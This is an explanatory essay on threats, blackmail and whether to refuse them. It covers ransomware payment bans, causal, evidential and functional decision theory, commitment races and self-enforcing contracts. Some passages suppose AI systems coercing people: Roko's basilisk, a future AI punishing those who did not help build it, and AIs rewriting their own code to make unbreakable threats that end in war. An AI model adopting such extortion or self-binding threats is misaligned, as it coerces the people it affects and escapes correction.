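
Each payment also helps keep the crime profitable, which harms people other than the victim who pays. Cartwright and colleagues argue that such effects justify some outside intervention, and several governments have chosen to restrict payment. North Carolina passed a law in 2021 that forbids state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware attackers or communicating with them. Florida banned payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities in 2022. In July 2025 the British government announced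 that it would go ahead with a ban on payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, but other businesses would still be able to pay.

The effect of a ban of this kind depends on how attackers choose their victims. Those who spread ransomware indiscriminately will still hit town halls as long as enough other victims pay, and the town halls will lose their files. Attackers who pick their targets can avoid public bodies and attack private companies instead. Cartwright and colleagues saw a trend towards targeted attacks on large organisations. That trend makes a ban more likely to protect the bodies it covers, but also more likely to move attacks elsewhere.

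A fall in reported payments alone would not show that such a ban deters anyone. Public bodies might be paying through consultants, or hiding attacks because they had paid illegally. A fair test would compare attacks on public bodies in North Carolina and Florida with attacks on similar bodies in other states, before and after the bans. It should also count attacks on private firms, allow for improvements in backups and policing, and include the harm done when services stopped because a victim refused to pay.

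### Single threats of extreme harm

Most of this evidence comes from threateners who could learn from earlier cases. A kidnapper can see that France has paid and choose a French hostage, and a government that refuses today may protect other citizens from being kidnapped later. A target that will face only one threat has no record of refusals and no later victims to protect, so the finding that concessions encourage more kidnappings gives it little reason to refuse. Such a target needs evidence that threateners stay away when they expect a refusal, and the studies disagree about whether they do.

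Even the most favourable estimate of how well refusal deters threats would not justify it against an extreme punishment. In the earlier example, with a punishment of 1,000,000, a refusal policy was worthwhile only if it led to fewer than one executed threat in 200,000 occasions. Brandt and colleagues credit refusal with avoiding an 87% rise in kidnappings, so it cut them by a little under half. If refusal halved extreme threats, from one occasion in two to one in four, and the threatener carried out every one, the rate of executed threats would still be 50,000 times that limit.

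A single threatener may be less likely to carry out his threat than a kidnapper with other hostages to sell, because the punishment wouldn't help him collect from anyone else. But he may value the punishment for itself, as the captors of some American hostages apparently did. The ransom figures show that some threateners carry out the punishment even when the other side has said for decades that it will never pay, but they can't show how many of the people able to threaten extreme harm value punishment for itself.

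## Refusing by policy, without a binding device

A target that faces only one threat has no reputation to protect, and it may have no lock or forfeit that binds it to refuse. Premise 3 requires it to refuse anyway, even though refusing loses 100 and giving in loses 10. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent would do this, because they disagree about what makes a choice rational.

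### Three kinds of decision theory

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act that it expects to have the best effects. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses the act that it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, so it also considers things that the act indicates but does not cause. The two theories usually recommend the same act, but they can recommend different acts when someone has already predicted the agent's choice, because the choice is then evidence about the prediction but can no longer affect it.

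Under a policy-based theory, the agent works out the best general policy and then follows it, even when the policy requires an act that leaves it worse off. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, the agent compares policies as if it had not yet observed anything. It then looks up what the best policy requires in its actual situation.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains how a prediction can depend on a later choice. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048 because they do the same sum. Likewise, a good predictor works out the agent's decision by doing the same calculation before the agent does. The agent should therefore ask what would happen if that calculation came out differently, both in its own head and in the predictor's. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and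 Soares, 2020) presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

Yudkowsky and Soares test the theories on a case of blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless he wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it and sends him a letter only if she predicts that he will pay. A victim who follows causal or evidential decision theory pays once he gets the letter, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. A victim who follows functional decision theory would refuse even after getting the letter, because he reasons that she sends it only to people who would pay.

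However, a functional decision theorist refuses only if the blackmailer's error rate is low enough. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse, refusing loses $900 on average and paying loses $1,000, so the theorist refuses. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing loses $1,100 on average, so the theorist pays. The threshold is the demand divided by the punishment, so the theorist gives in to a threat of extreme punishment unless the blackmailer almost never misjudges people.

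An agent that follows causal decision theory can see the advantage of refusing before any threat arrives, and it would often rewrite its own decision rules to refuse if it could. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case in which it wouldn't. A researcher has a copy of the original code of an AI that trades shares. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of payment. The AI can change itself after he takes the copy but before he decides whether to release the virus.

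An AI that reasons causally would conclude that changing itself has no effect on what the researcher finds in the old code. If he finds an AI that pays, he will release the virus anyway, and an AI that can no longer pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The AI therefore leaves itself as it is, and might even pay $49 million to avoid the change. If it reasoned instead that the copy would reach the same conclusion, it would change itself, and the researcher would expect a refusal.

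### Letters about termites

Some demands look like this kind of blackmail but call for a different analysis. In a case called XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", a woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of these is true: she has termites, or she will pay on receiving the letter.

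Under evidential decision theory she pays, because once she has the letter, paying is a sure sign that the house is sound. But whether the house had termites was settled before he wrote to her. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. If she would pay, the letter comes whenever the house is sound, and she loses $10,990 on average. If she would refuse, it comes only when the house is infested, and she loses $10,000 on average. Paying adds $990 to her expected loss without making termites any less likely, so refusing is right, and it is what she does under both causal and functional decision theory.

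In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a more active predictor, who infests the homes of people he predicts would refuse to pay. He threatens everyone equally often, so a policy of refusing no longer prevents his letters. If his predictions are good, people who would pay lose $1,000 and people who would refuse lose $1,000,000.

By the time a letter arrives, though, the house either has termites or doesn't, and paying $1,000 won't remove them. A causal decision theorist therefore refuses, and usually has termites. She can say that the predictor rewards people for paying pointlessly, and that this doesn't make paying rational. A functional decision theorist pays, because she thinks the infestation depended on the same calculation she is now completing.

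| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay | Pays | Pays | Refuses, if her predictions are good enough |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| The predictor infests the homes of people who would refuse | Refuses | Pays | Pays |

Functional decision theory therefore defends against only some threats. An agent that follows it refuses if refusing would have prevented the threat, and gives in if giving in would have prevented the harm. This gives threateners a reason to become more like the active predictor, and to bind themselves to make threats and carry them out whatever the target's policy is.

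### The case for following the policy, and the case against

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that refusing the ordinary blackmailer is rational because people who refuse her end up with more of what they want. A victim who follows causal decision theory would pay beforehand for a device that forced him to refuse. It seems odd to call the device a good purchase and the refusal a mistake. Functional decision theorists don't need the device because they "always act as they would have precommitted to act". Soares and Fallenstein add that choosing by policy gives an agent more options, since it can still respond to each situation separately whenever that works best. An agent that always responds to each situation separately can't always imitate the best policy.

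The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal, found this unconvincing. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and who knows that nothing like this will ever happen to him again. Schwarz thinks this person would be insane not to pay. Since he has already been blackmailed, "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table," and telling him that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed doesn't help him.

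Schwarz also questions the claim that people who refuse do better. Among people who received the blackmail letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers come out ahead only if we count everyone who never received a letter because the blackmailer expected them to refuse. Schwarz accepts that someone designing an agent would want to count them, but doubts that this is the right test of a choice. One reader objected that a perfect predictor would never blackmail a refuser, so the case where refusing does worse is impossible. Schwarz replied that his blackmailer is very reliable but not infallible.

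In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill turned the same complaint into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of each option's payoff should choose the option with the highest. His example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and no one will ever predict your behaviour again.

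Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though you will burn. If your policy is to take the left box, the predictor almost certainly leaves it empty and you save $100. Taking the right box is a better policy only if you would give up more than $100 trillion trillion to avoid burning to death. The same calculation applies to an extreme punishment when a policy of refusing almost always prevents it.

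Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, replied that we can't judge the choice without asking how people come to face it. The case's description implies that nearly everyone who would take the left box finds it empty, so taking the left box is the best policy given those odds. Another commenter pointed out that the answer also depends on what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If it saw an empty left box, you can avoid ever burning by adopting a policy of taking the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb. The same applies to blackmail, because a policy of refusing deters a threatener only if he predicts what the target will do once threatened.

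Demski's reply explains why someone would want to be a person who takes the left box. But the person looking at the bomb still gets nothing in return for dying, and anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will see no reason to die for a policy that has already failed. However, a target that accepts this principle would also give in to any threat it was certain the threatener would carry out, as long as the punishment was worse than giving in. Threateners who know that the target accepts the principle have good reason to threaten it.

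Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for functional decision theory only in what they call fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) objects that a government could torture everyone who believes the theory. A reader replied that someone could just as well punish the followers of any other theory. The restriction is reasonable, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no precise definition of fairness.

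Schwarz suggests that agents could also be made to refuse by giving them different desires. Someone too proud to submit to a blackmailer can follow causal decision theory and still refuse, because giving in would hurt him more than the punishment. His pride would have to matter to him as much as the forfeits discussed earlier, so to refuse under threat of an extreme punishment, he would have to care about little else.

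### Threateners who only guess

Functional decision theory protects a target only if the threatener's prediction depends on the target's reasoning. MacAskill points out that most predictions don't. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to choose one way and English people another, and still be right more often than chance. On the most natural reading of the theory, this is just a correlation, so the agent ignores it and chooses as a causal decision theorist would. Similarly, a kidnapper who expects payment because his victim's family is Italian hasn't worked out what that family would decide, so their refusal does nothing to change his earlier guess.

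Many cases lie between a crude guess and a perfect simulation, and MacAskill sees no natural point at which the right choice should switch. It may also be unclear whether two machines are doing the same calculation. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It is doing the same calculation as ours only if the sign means the opposite of what it means here, and nothing inside the machine determines what the sign means.

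Schwarz finds a related gap in the mathematics. The agent has to suppose that a function gives a different answer from the one it actually gives, which is mathematically impossible. In ordinary logic, anything follows from an impossibility, so the agent could just as well conclude that refusing attracts threats. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for deciding what else would change if the function's answer did, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The answer seems obvious in their blackmail cases because they specify how the predictor works, but a real target usually has to guess.

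### Whether a target can intend to refuse

A puzzle that came out of the study of nuclear deterrence suggests that an agent that follows causal decision theory can't protect itself simply by resolving to refuse. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink.

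You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will have a good reason not to drink the toxin and no reason to drink it. If you can't intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do, you can't win the million. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, it is widely but not universally agreed that ordinary rational people couldn't form the intention just by deciding to.

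The target in the running example would like to intend to refuse, because doing so might keep the threatener away. But it can foresee that if a threat came anyway, giving in would be better for it by 90. Unlike the person with the toxin, the target will probably never have to carry out its intention. That makes the intention more attractive but gives the target no better reason to refuse if a threat comes.

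The philosopher David Gauthier thought it could be rational both to have such intentions and to act on them. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) explains that Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis regarded whether to make a threat and whether to carry it out as logically independent questions. Gauthier held that if making the threat is rational, carrying it out needs no separate justification. In the toxin case, someone who will drink the toxin can sincerely intend to drink it, and gains a million dollars in exchange for a day of illness. By the same reasoning, if a policy of refusing threats is rational, so is each refusal made under it.

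Parfit's island example, in which a man who ignores threats refuses to hand over a coconut and dies as a result, is a severe test of this view. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports that Gauthier once accepted that the man acts rationally but later revised his view. On the revised position in Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), as MacIntosh (2022) summarises it, acting on an intention is never rational if you expect doing so to make your life worse than if you had never had the intention.

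Drinking the toxin passes this test, since anyone who never intended to drink it would not have received the million. Dying over a coconut fails it, and so does refusing the threat in the running example if the target only ever faces that one threat. A target that had never intended to refuse would have lost 10 instead of 100. Gauthier also held that you can rationally intend to do something only if you can expect that doing it will be rational, so the target can't rationally intend to refuse if it expects to have to follow through and lose 100.

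The test is easier to pass if a policy of refusing has already deterred many threats. If the target would otherwise have given in to ten earlier threats as well as this one, losing 10 each time, it would have lost 110 in all. It is therefore still better off after a single punishment of 100. When the punishment is 1,000,000, the policy must have deterred at least 100,000 earlier threats to pass. Gauthier's later view therefore gives very little support to refusing when the punishment is extreme.

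### When the target chooses its policy

A policy-based agent also needs a point in the past from which to judge its policies. Suppose the target once believed that threateners misjudge refusers one time in 100, then learns that this threatener misjudges them one time in five. Refusing has an expected loss of 1 under its earlier beliefs and 20 under its later ones. Paying loses 10 either way, so it is better only under the later beliefs.

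MacAskill makes a similar point with an example. Someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones but, after tasting both, prefers hummus. MacAskill says it would be silly for him to choose avocado because it was the better bet before he tasted them. Demski answers that the best policy was always to eat whichever he turned out to like, so he can use what he has learned without abandoning the policy.

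The target could likewise plan to refuse careful threateners and give in to careless ones. But threateners who knew this would try to look careless. The target therefore has to decide which evidence should affect its response, and to do that it needs some idea of what threateners are like before it meets any. Demski uses the probabilities given in the statement of the decision problem. That works for a puzzle, but nobody gives a real target these probabilities.

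The results become strange if the target reasons from a point very far back. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably never have been born. He values existing, even miserably, so the theory has him become a father although he already exists. Similarly, in counterfactual mugging, an agent has to pay for a gain it can no longer receive because a coin fell the wrong way.

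Someone who chooses a policy today avoids most of these oddities, because she can judge it by everything she now knows. The policy protects her against threateners who decide later, based on what she is like by then. But like the AI whose code the researcher had copied, she is still exposed to a threatener who relies on what he learned about her before she chose the policy, unless she also accepts that her present choice and his earlier prediction depend on the same reasoning.

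### How much of the dispute is about words

Both sides agree that a known refuser faces fewer threats, and that refusing a threat the threatener will carry out is worse than giving in. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks much of the remaining disagreement is semantic, because the two sides mean different things by words like "right". MacAskill's preferred view accommodates both sides, because it lets us judge acts, dispositions and rules separately by their expected effects. A disposition to refuse may then be right even though the act of refusing is irrational. Parfit reached the same two conclusions.

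However, a target facing a threat has to pay or refuse, whatever it calls rational. If it approves of the disposition to refuse but always acts on its judgment of the act, it will pay, and a good predictor will have expected that. To benefit from the disposition, it has to be an agent that would actually refuse, even on the rare occasion when refusing leads to disaster. People sometimes keep resolutions they have come to regret, but it is much harder to believe that someone would do so when paying loses her 10, refusing loses her 1,000,000, and she thinks paying is the better act.

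### Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a threat that nobody sends. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a very powerful future AI that would rather have existed sooner. It might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help create it, so that fear of the punishment would make people help now. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made the idea much better known.

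The AI can't send a message into the past. The person has to work out what the AI would do, and the AI has to work out how the person would have responded. People who discuss such cases call them acausal extortion. This one depends on several assumptions:

1. Someone will build an AI that is able to punish people who are alive today. If they have died by then, it would have to punish simulated copies of them, and they would need a reason to care now about what happens to those copies.
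2. The AI will be able to tell who knew about the idea and how they responded to it.
3. People today can predict the AI well enough that whether they help depends on what it will really do.
4. The AI will carry out the punishment, although by then it will be too late to change what anyone did.

Someone who believed all this could have reason to help under any of the three decision theories, since helping would prevent her punishment. Only the AI needs an unusual theory, because an AI that followed causal decision theory would see that punishing people has no good effects and would leave them alone.

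A common reply is that anyone worried by the idea can adopt a policy of refusing. The AI has no reason to punish people except to influence them, so the punishment counts as a threat by the no-proposal baseline. If the AI can predict people as well as the story requires, it will know who would have refused, and it gains nothing by threatening them.

A refusal policy is not a complete answer for someone who accepts the assumptions. The AI would respond to what a person would really do, and someone who has merely announced a policy might give in if she became frightened enough. The AI might also punish everyone who didn't help, either because it couldn't tell firm refusers from people who might have wavered or because exceptions would weaken the threat to others. Or it might have bound itself to punish refusers regardless of their policies, just as they have bound themselves to refuse. If the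 punishment is extreme, a policy of refusing is worthwhile only if it almost never fails.

There are better reasons to reject the assumptions themselves. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or not, and punishing them would use resources that it could spend on its goals. Policy-based theories can still justify the punishment, since they allow an agent to do something useless now if being the kind of agent that does it brought a benefit earlier. But that requires the AI's actual policy to have affected how people behaved.

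Suppose the AI has the threatener's payoffs from the running example, and that hardly anyone would help it without a threat. It gains 20 from each person who helps and loses 1 by punishing each person who doesn't. A policy of punishing is worthwhile only if it raises each person's chance of helping by at least 1 in 21. A very powerful AI might lose much less by punishing, so a smaller increase would be enough, but it would still need some increase.

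It is hard to see how a future AI's policy on punishment could affect whether people help it today. A blackmailer with a copy of her victim's code can work out what the victim will do, but nobody today has the code of an AI that doesn't exist yet. People who worry about the basilisk are responding to a story, and they would worry just as much if the real AI was never going to punish anyone, so its policy has no influence on whether they help. An AI that followed functional decision theory would see no connection between punishing people and having received their help, so it would have no reason to punish them.

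Anyone who obeys an imagined threatener also has to consider others with opposite demands. A future AI might punish people who helped to create it recklessly, or people who gave in to extortion. There is no evidence that an AI which punishes people for not helping is more likely than these, so helping could be as dangerous as doing nothing. But if the punishments had no limit, the opposing threats would have to balance almost exactly for this objection to work, as with Pascal's mugging. That makes it weaker on its own than the other two objections, which leave the AI with no reason to punish anyone, however large the punishment.

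## Threateners who bind themselves too

A policy of refusing deters a threatener only if he is free not to make the threat (premise 5). He may find it worthwhile to give up that freedom.

In a hypothetical town, nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. Several people plan to blackmail a newly elected mayor over her secrets, so she livestreams a session in which a hypnotist makes her unable to give in to blackmail. The blackmailers see that they would get nothing and drop their plans. After that, every new mayor does the same on her first day in office. But on the night of the next election, the local crime boss sends the winner a video of his own session, in which the hypnotist compels him to blackmail her whether or not she can give in.

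With the same payoffs as before, the new mayor loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses and the blackmailer publishes her secrets. Being hypnotized to refuse would now lose her 100, so she cancels her appointment and pays, and he gains 20. If she had gone to the hypnotist first and he had known about it, he would have left her alone.

Whoever binds first therefore wins, as long as the other side finds out in time. Suppose instead that both have their sessions on the same evening and hear about each other's the next morning. He has to blackmail her and she has to refuse, so he ends up with −1 and she ends up with −100. Each would have done better by skipping their own session.

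A mayor who expects this trick could visit the hypnotist during her campaign and refuse to open any videos from the boss. This protects her only if he knows about her refusal before he binds himself, because he can then see that his video would change nothing. But he can also start earlier, by binding himself to blackmail whoever wins the next election.

The boss also complicates premise 2, that a threatener makes a threat only because he expects to gain by it. When he blackmails a mayor who can't give in, he knows he will lose by it, but he went to the hypnotist expecting to gain. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues more generally that although a fight leaves both sides worse off than some deal would have, agents who are unsure about each other may still think the risk of a fight worth taking.

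Anger can partly bind people to their threats. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) ran a laboratory game in which one player can share, which gives her $7 and her partner $13, or grab. If she grabs, her partner can accept $3 and leave her with $17, or punish her so that both get nothing. A partner who cared only about money would accept the $3. When partners could send a message first, their threats made them more likely to punish and deterred grabbing.

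In this model, a player becomes angry when the best he can still get is less than he expected. Suppose he expected $13 and can now get only $3, while the other player keeps $17. He is frustrated by 10, and he dislikes each dollar she keeps in proportion to that frustration. If his sensitivity to anger is above about 0.018, he would rather give up his $3 than let her keep the $17. Sending a threat raises his expectations, so he is angrier if she ignores it. By the same reasoning, a refusal is most dangerous when it surprises a blackmailer, because he was counting on the money and may punish at his own expense. If he foresaw the refusal, he has little to be angry about.

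### The symmetry objection

The mayor's case suggests a general objection to refusing in advance. In the table below, each side either follows its rule whatever the other does or adapts to the other's rule. Each cell lists the target's payoff first.

| | Threatener stays away from anyone who would refuse him | Threatener threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Target refuses everyone | 0, 0 | −100, −1 |
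| Target gives in only to threateners who threaten everyone | 0, 0 | −10, +20 |

For any reason a target has to refuse unconditionally, a threatener has a matching reason to threaten unconditionally. The target refuses everyone because a threatener who sees this will do best by staying away, and the threatener threatens everyone because a target who sees this will do best by giving in. Each rule works only if the other side adapts to it.

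Giving in only to threateners who threaten everyone looks safer than refusing everyone, since it never does worse against a given threatener. Functional decision theory recommends roughly this rule and shares its weakness, which is that a threatener who knows the target follows it gains 20 by binding himself to threaten everyone. He has a reason not to bind himself only if the target refuses everyone.

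The target's better rule depends on what share of threateners have already bound themselves. Suppose the others check the target's rule and then choose their best response to it. A target that refuses everyone loses 100 to each threatener who was already bound and nothing to the others. A target that gives in to bound threateners loses 10 to every threatener, because the others bind themselves once they see its rule. Refusing everyone is better only if fewer than one in ten threateners were already bound. The threatener's break-even point is still one in 21, so he gains by threatening everyone if more than that share of targets will adapt to him.

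The two arguments have the same form but different stakes. With a punishment of 1,000,000, the target should refuse everyone only if fewer than one threatener in 100,000 has already bound himself. A punishment of that size doesn't change the threatener's threshold.

A target might answer the objection by considering motives. It would step aside for a falling boulder, but it would refuse a man who had turned himself into a boulder in the hope that people would step aside. This distinction is sensible and matches the no-proposal baseline. But with the crime boss, the mayor would act just as he would if he refused everyone. The boss stays away if he foresees the refusal, but the mayor loses 100 if the boss has already been to the hypnotist.

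### The race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes the contest that results when both sides see the advantage of binding first. He calls agents bullies and cowards if they choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents threaten anyone likely to give in, and they yield to any credible threat unless they need to resist it to protect their reputation. His model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out his steering wheel, the other has to swerve, so each wants to throw his out first.

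Which side commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Suppose the mayor is an excellent judge of character and can tell on Monday that the boss will bind himself on Friday, whatever she does. If she chooses by consequences, she will decide to pay before he has done anything. The boss can't predict mayors at all, so nothing he might have learned about her holds him back, and she loses 10 because she was able to predict him.

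She could protect herself by fixing her rule before studying him, but she would have to choose it without knowing what he is like. Information helps an agent choose well, but if others know that the agent responds to information, they can influence what it does. Even thinking about an opponent's incentives may reveal what he will probably do, so an agent that worries about being influenced has a reason to commit before it has thought much.

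Early commitments can be bad ones. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves to punish bullying and discover years later that they define it differently. Suppose they have to divide 100 units of land, and the first AI can use all of it but the second can use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each AI 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, so the first AI gets about 67 and the second 33. If the first AI has adopted the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the second has adopted Nash's, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war over a difference of 17 units.

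Kokotajlo argues that capable agents may not avoid this even if they see it coming, because they would all gain by learning more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others. He thinks such disasters are fairly rare among people partly because people are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't make an unbreakable commitment to do it. An AI might be able to make one by changing its own code. Kokotajlo is not certain that races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

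The pressure to commit quickly may be weaker than the word "race" suggests. An agent loses its chance only when it learns what the other side has committed to, not at a set time. It could therefore study bargaining in general for a long time, as long as it didn't examine any particular opponent. This would prevent the most careless commitments. But an opponent might commit in the meantime, and if the agent then commits without looking, the two commitments will conflict.

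*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes another remedy for careless commitments. An agent that becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered would revise its original beliefs to include it, then ask which policy it would have chosen with those revised beliefs. In the land example, an AI that had never heard of Nash's solution could reconsider, but one that had considered both solutions and chosen the one that gave it more would have no reason to change its mind.

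### Programs that read each other

A player can make a commitment that depends on the other player's commitment. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before acting. His best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. His solution, as described in DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and if one player instead submits a program that defects, the other player's program defects too.

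Conditional commitments can be circular. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) describes two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. The same problem would arise if the target's program and the threatener's program each ran the other to see what it would do. The paper avoids this by letting a commitment depend only on which commitment the other side has chosen, rather than on what the other side finally does. Each advertisement must then give a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

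They proved that in a two-player game, every outcome that gives both players at least as much as they could secure against a hostile opponent is an equilibrium for some pair of such commitments. In the running example, the threatener can secure 0 by staying away, and the target can limit its loss to 10 by giving in. Peace, where both get 0, is therefore an equilibrium. The outcome where the target always gives in to the threat, losing 10 while the threatener gains 20, is also an equilibrium, as is a lottery between the two.

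In some equilibria, threats are sometimes carried out. Suppose the two programs share a lottery under which the threatener is paid 5% of the time, punishes a refusal 5% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The target loses 5.5 on average and the threatener gains 0.95. If the target departs from this arrangement, the threatener's program always threatens, and the target loses at least 10. If the threatener departs from it, the target's program always refuses, and the threatener gets at most 0. Neither would gain by changing programs alone, although both could do better under a different pair.

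DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this result to agents with private information, a common cause of fights. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. The second country has an 80% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak, so it would accept a share of at least 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. If the first country thinks there is a 20% chance that the army is strong, its best offer is 0.3, and a strong opponent will fight. The second country could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack.

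Conditional disclosure solves this problem. The second country's program reveals its strength only to a program that is committed to a fair settlement and won't exploit the information. Similarly, a threatener could prove to a doubtful target that he wasn't bluffing. This would prevent some threats from being carried out, but only because the target would give in. Better information prevents fights that come from mistakes, but it doesn't determine whether the result is peace or a successful threat.

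DiGiovanni and Clifton note that current systems lack these abilities. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* explains why they might remain hard to develop. AI systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to one another as human brains are to us. We know all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and how they connect, yet still can't fully explain its behaviour. Even a system that rewrote itself to be readable might have secretly arranged something in its environment beforehand. A much more capable third party might be able to verify commitments, but it would be expensive to run.

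A simple automatic device is easier to check than its owner, because its workings can be clear even when the owner's aren't. This may favour crude commitments over careful ones. For example, it is easy to inspect a device that publishes the mayor's secrets unless it receives a payment, but much harder to verify that an agent would refuse some threateners and give in to others depending on what it concluded about their motives.

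### Contracts that enforce themselves

Some programs of this kind already exist. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It can hold money, and once in place it runs without its creator's control. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) examines what happens when players can make irrevocable commitments of this sort that also depend on other players' commitments.

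In the simplest example, one player has a coin and can give it to a second player, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because nobody would destroy the world over it. If the second player can first install a program that triggers annihilation unless he receives the coin, the first player gives it to him.

Who commits first matters more when both players can commit. A new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine that enemy spies can read these letters, and that the enemy has ordered its own submarines to attack if the letters call for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then bring on the attack it was meant to deter, while forbidding it would leave Britain defenceless. If Britain had committed first, it could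 have threatened to attack unless the enemy renounced retaliation, and the enemy would have complied.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if letting the players commit, in any order, leaves its equilibrium outcomes unchanged. The running example is not resilient, because its outcome depends on who commits first. A computer can quickly check whether a game is resilient when there are two players who can see all earlier moves, but with more players the problem is intractable in general.

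A published design for online sales is vulnerable to a seller who can make binding threats. The buyer and seller each put down a deposit, the seller sends a digital item, and the buyer either accepts it or disputes it. The contract checks disputed items automatically, and a buyer who disputes a genuine item forfeits the deposit. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20. The buyer normally gains 40. But the seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer first commits to disputing the right one. Losing the deposit would cut the buyer's gain to 20, but that is still better than no sale, so the buyer agrees to make the false complaint.

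The seller gains no money from this attack, so only a seller who likes to hurt buyers when it costs him nothing would try it. A second design with the same purpose is resilient because it sends disputes to an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who forced a false complaint might lose the case. The rules of a game can therefore sometimes protect a target who has made no commitment, by making a successful threat unprofitable.

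### Why a threatener has to be believed twice

A threatener who binds himself to punish refusals also needs the target to believe that he will stop once it complies. If the boss can keep copies of the mayor's secrets, paying him once may only show him that she will pay again. If she expects more than ten demands of 10, she does better to refuse the first one and lose 100.

Baliga and Ely (2016), in *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, show how hard it is to make both beliefs credible. In their model, an interrogator holds a suspect who may or may not know something useful. In each period the interrogator demands information, and the suspect either reveals some that can be verified or is tortured. Torture is bad for the interrogator too, for example because it is abhorrent or because he could be questioning someone else.

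Suppose the interrogator starts with a 50% belief that the suspect is informed, and that an informed suspect has a 50% chance of talking in each period. His belief falls to 33% after one period of silence, 20% after two and 11% after three. Soon the chance of learning something is too small to justify another period of torture, so he stops. An informed suspect who foresees this has a reason to keep silent. If he talks, he proves that he is informed and gives the interrogator a reason to demand more.

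Baliga and Ely show that a torturer will continue against a silent suspect for only a limited number of periods, however valuable the information is. If he can reconsider every hour instead of every day, the limit is the same number of periods, so he can credibly threaten only hours of torture instead of days. As the periods become shorter, the value of torture to him shrinks towards zero. A known deadline, such as a bomb set to go off at noon, makes him worse off because he has to wait until shortly before it to begin. Without the deadline, the suspect has no assurance that the torture will end.

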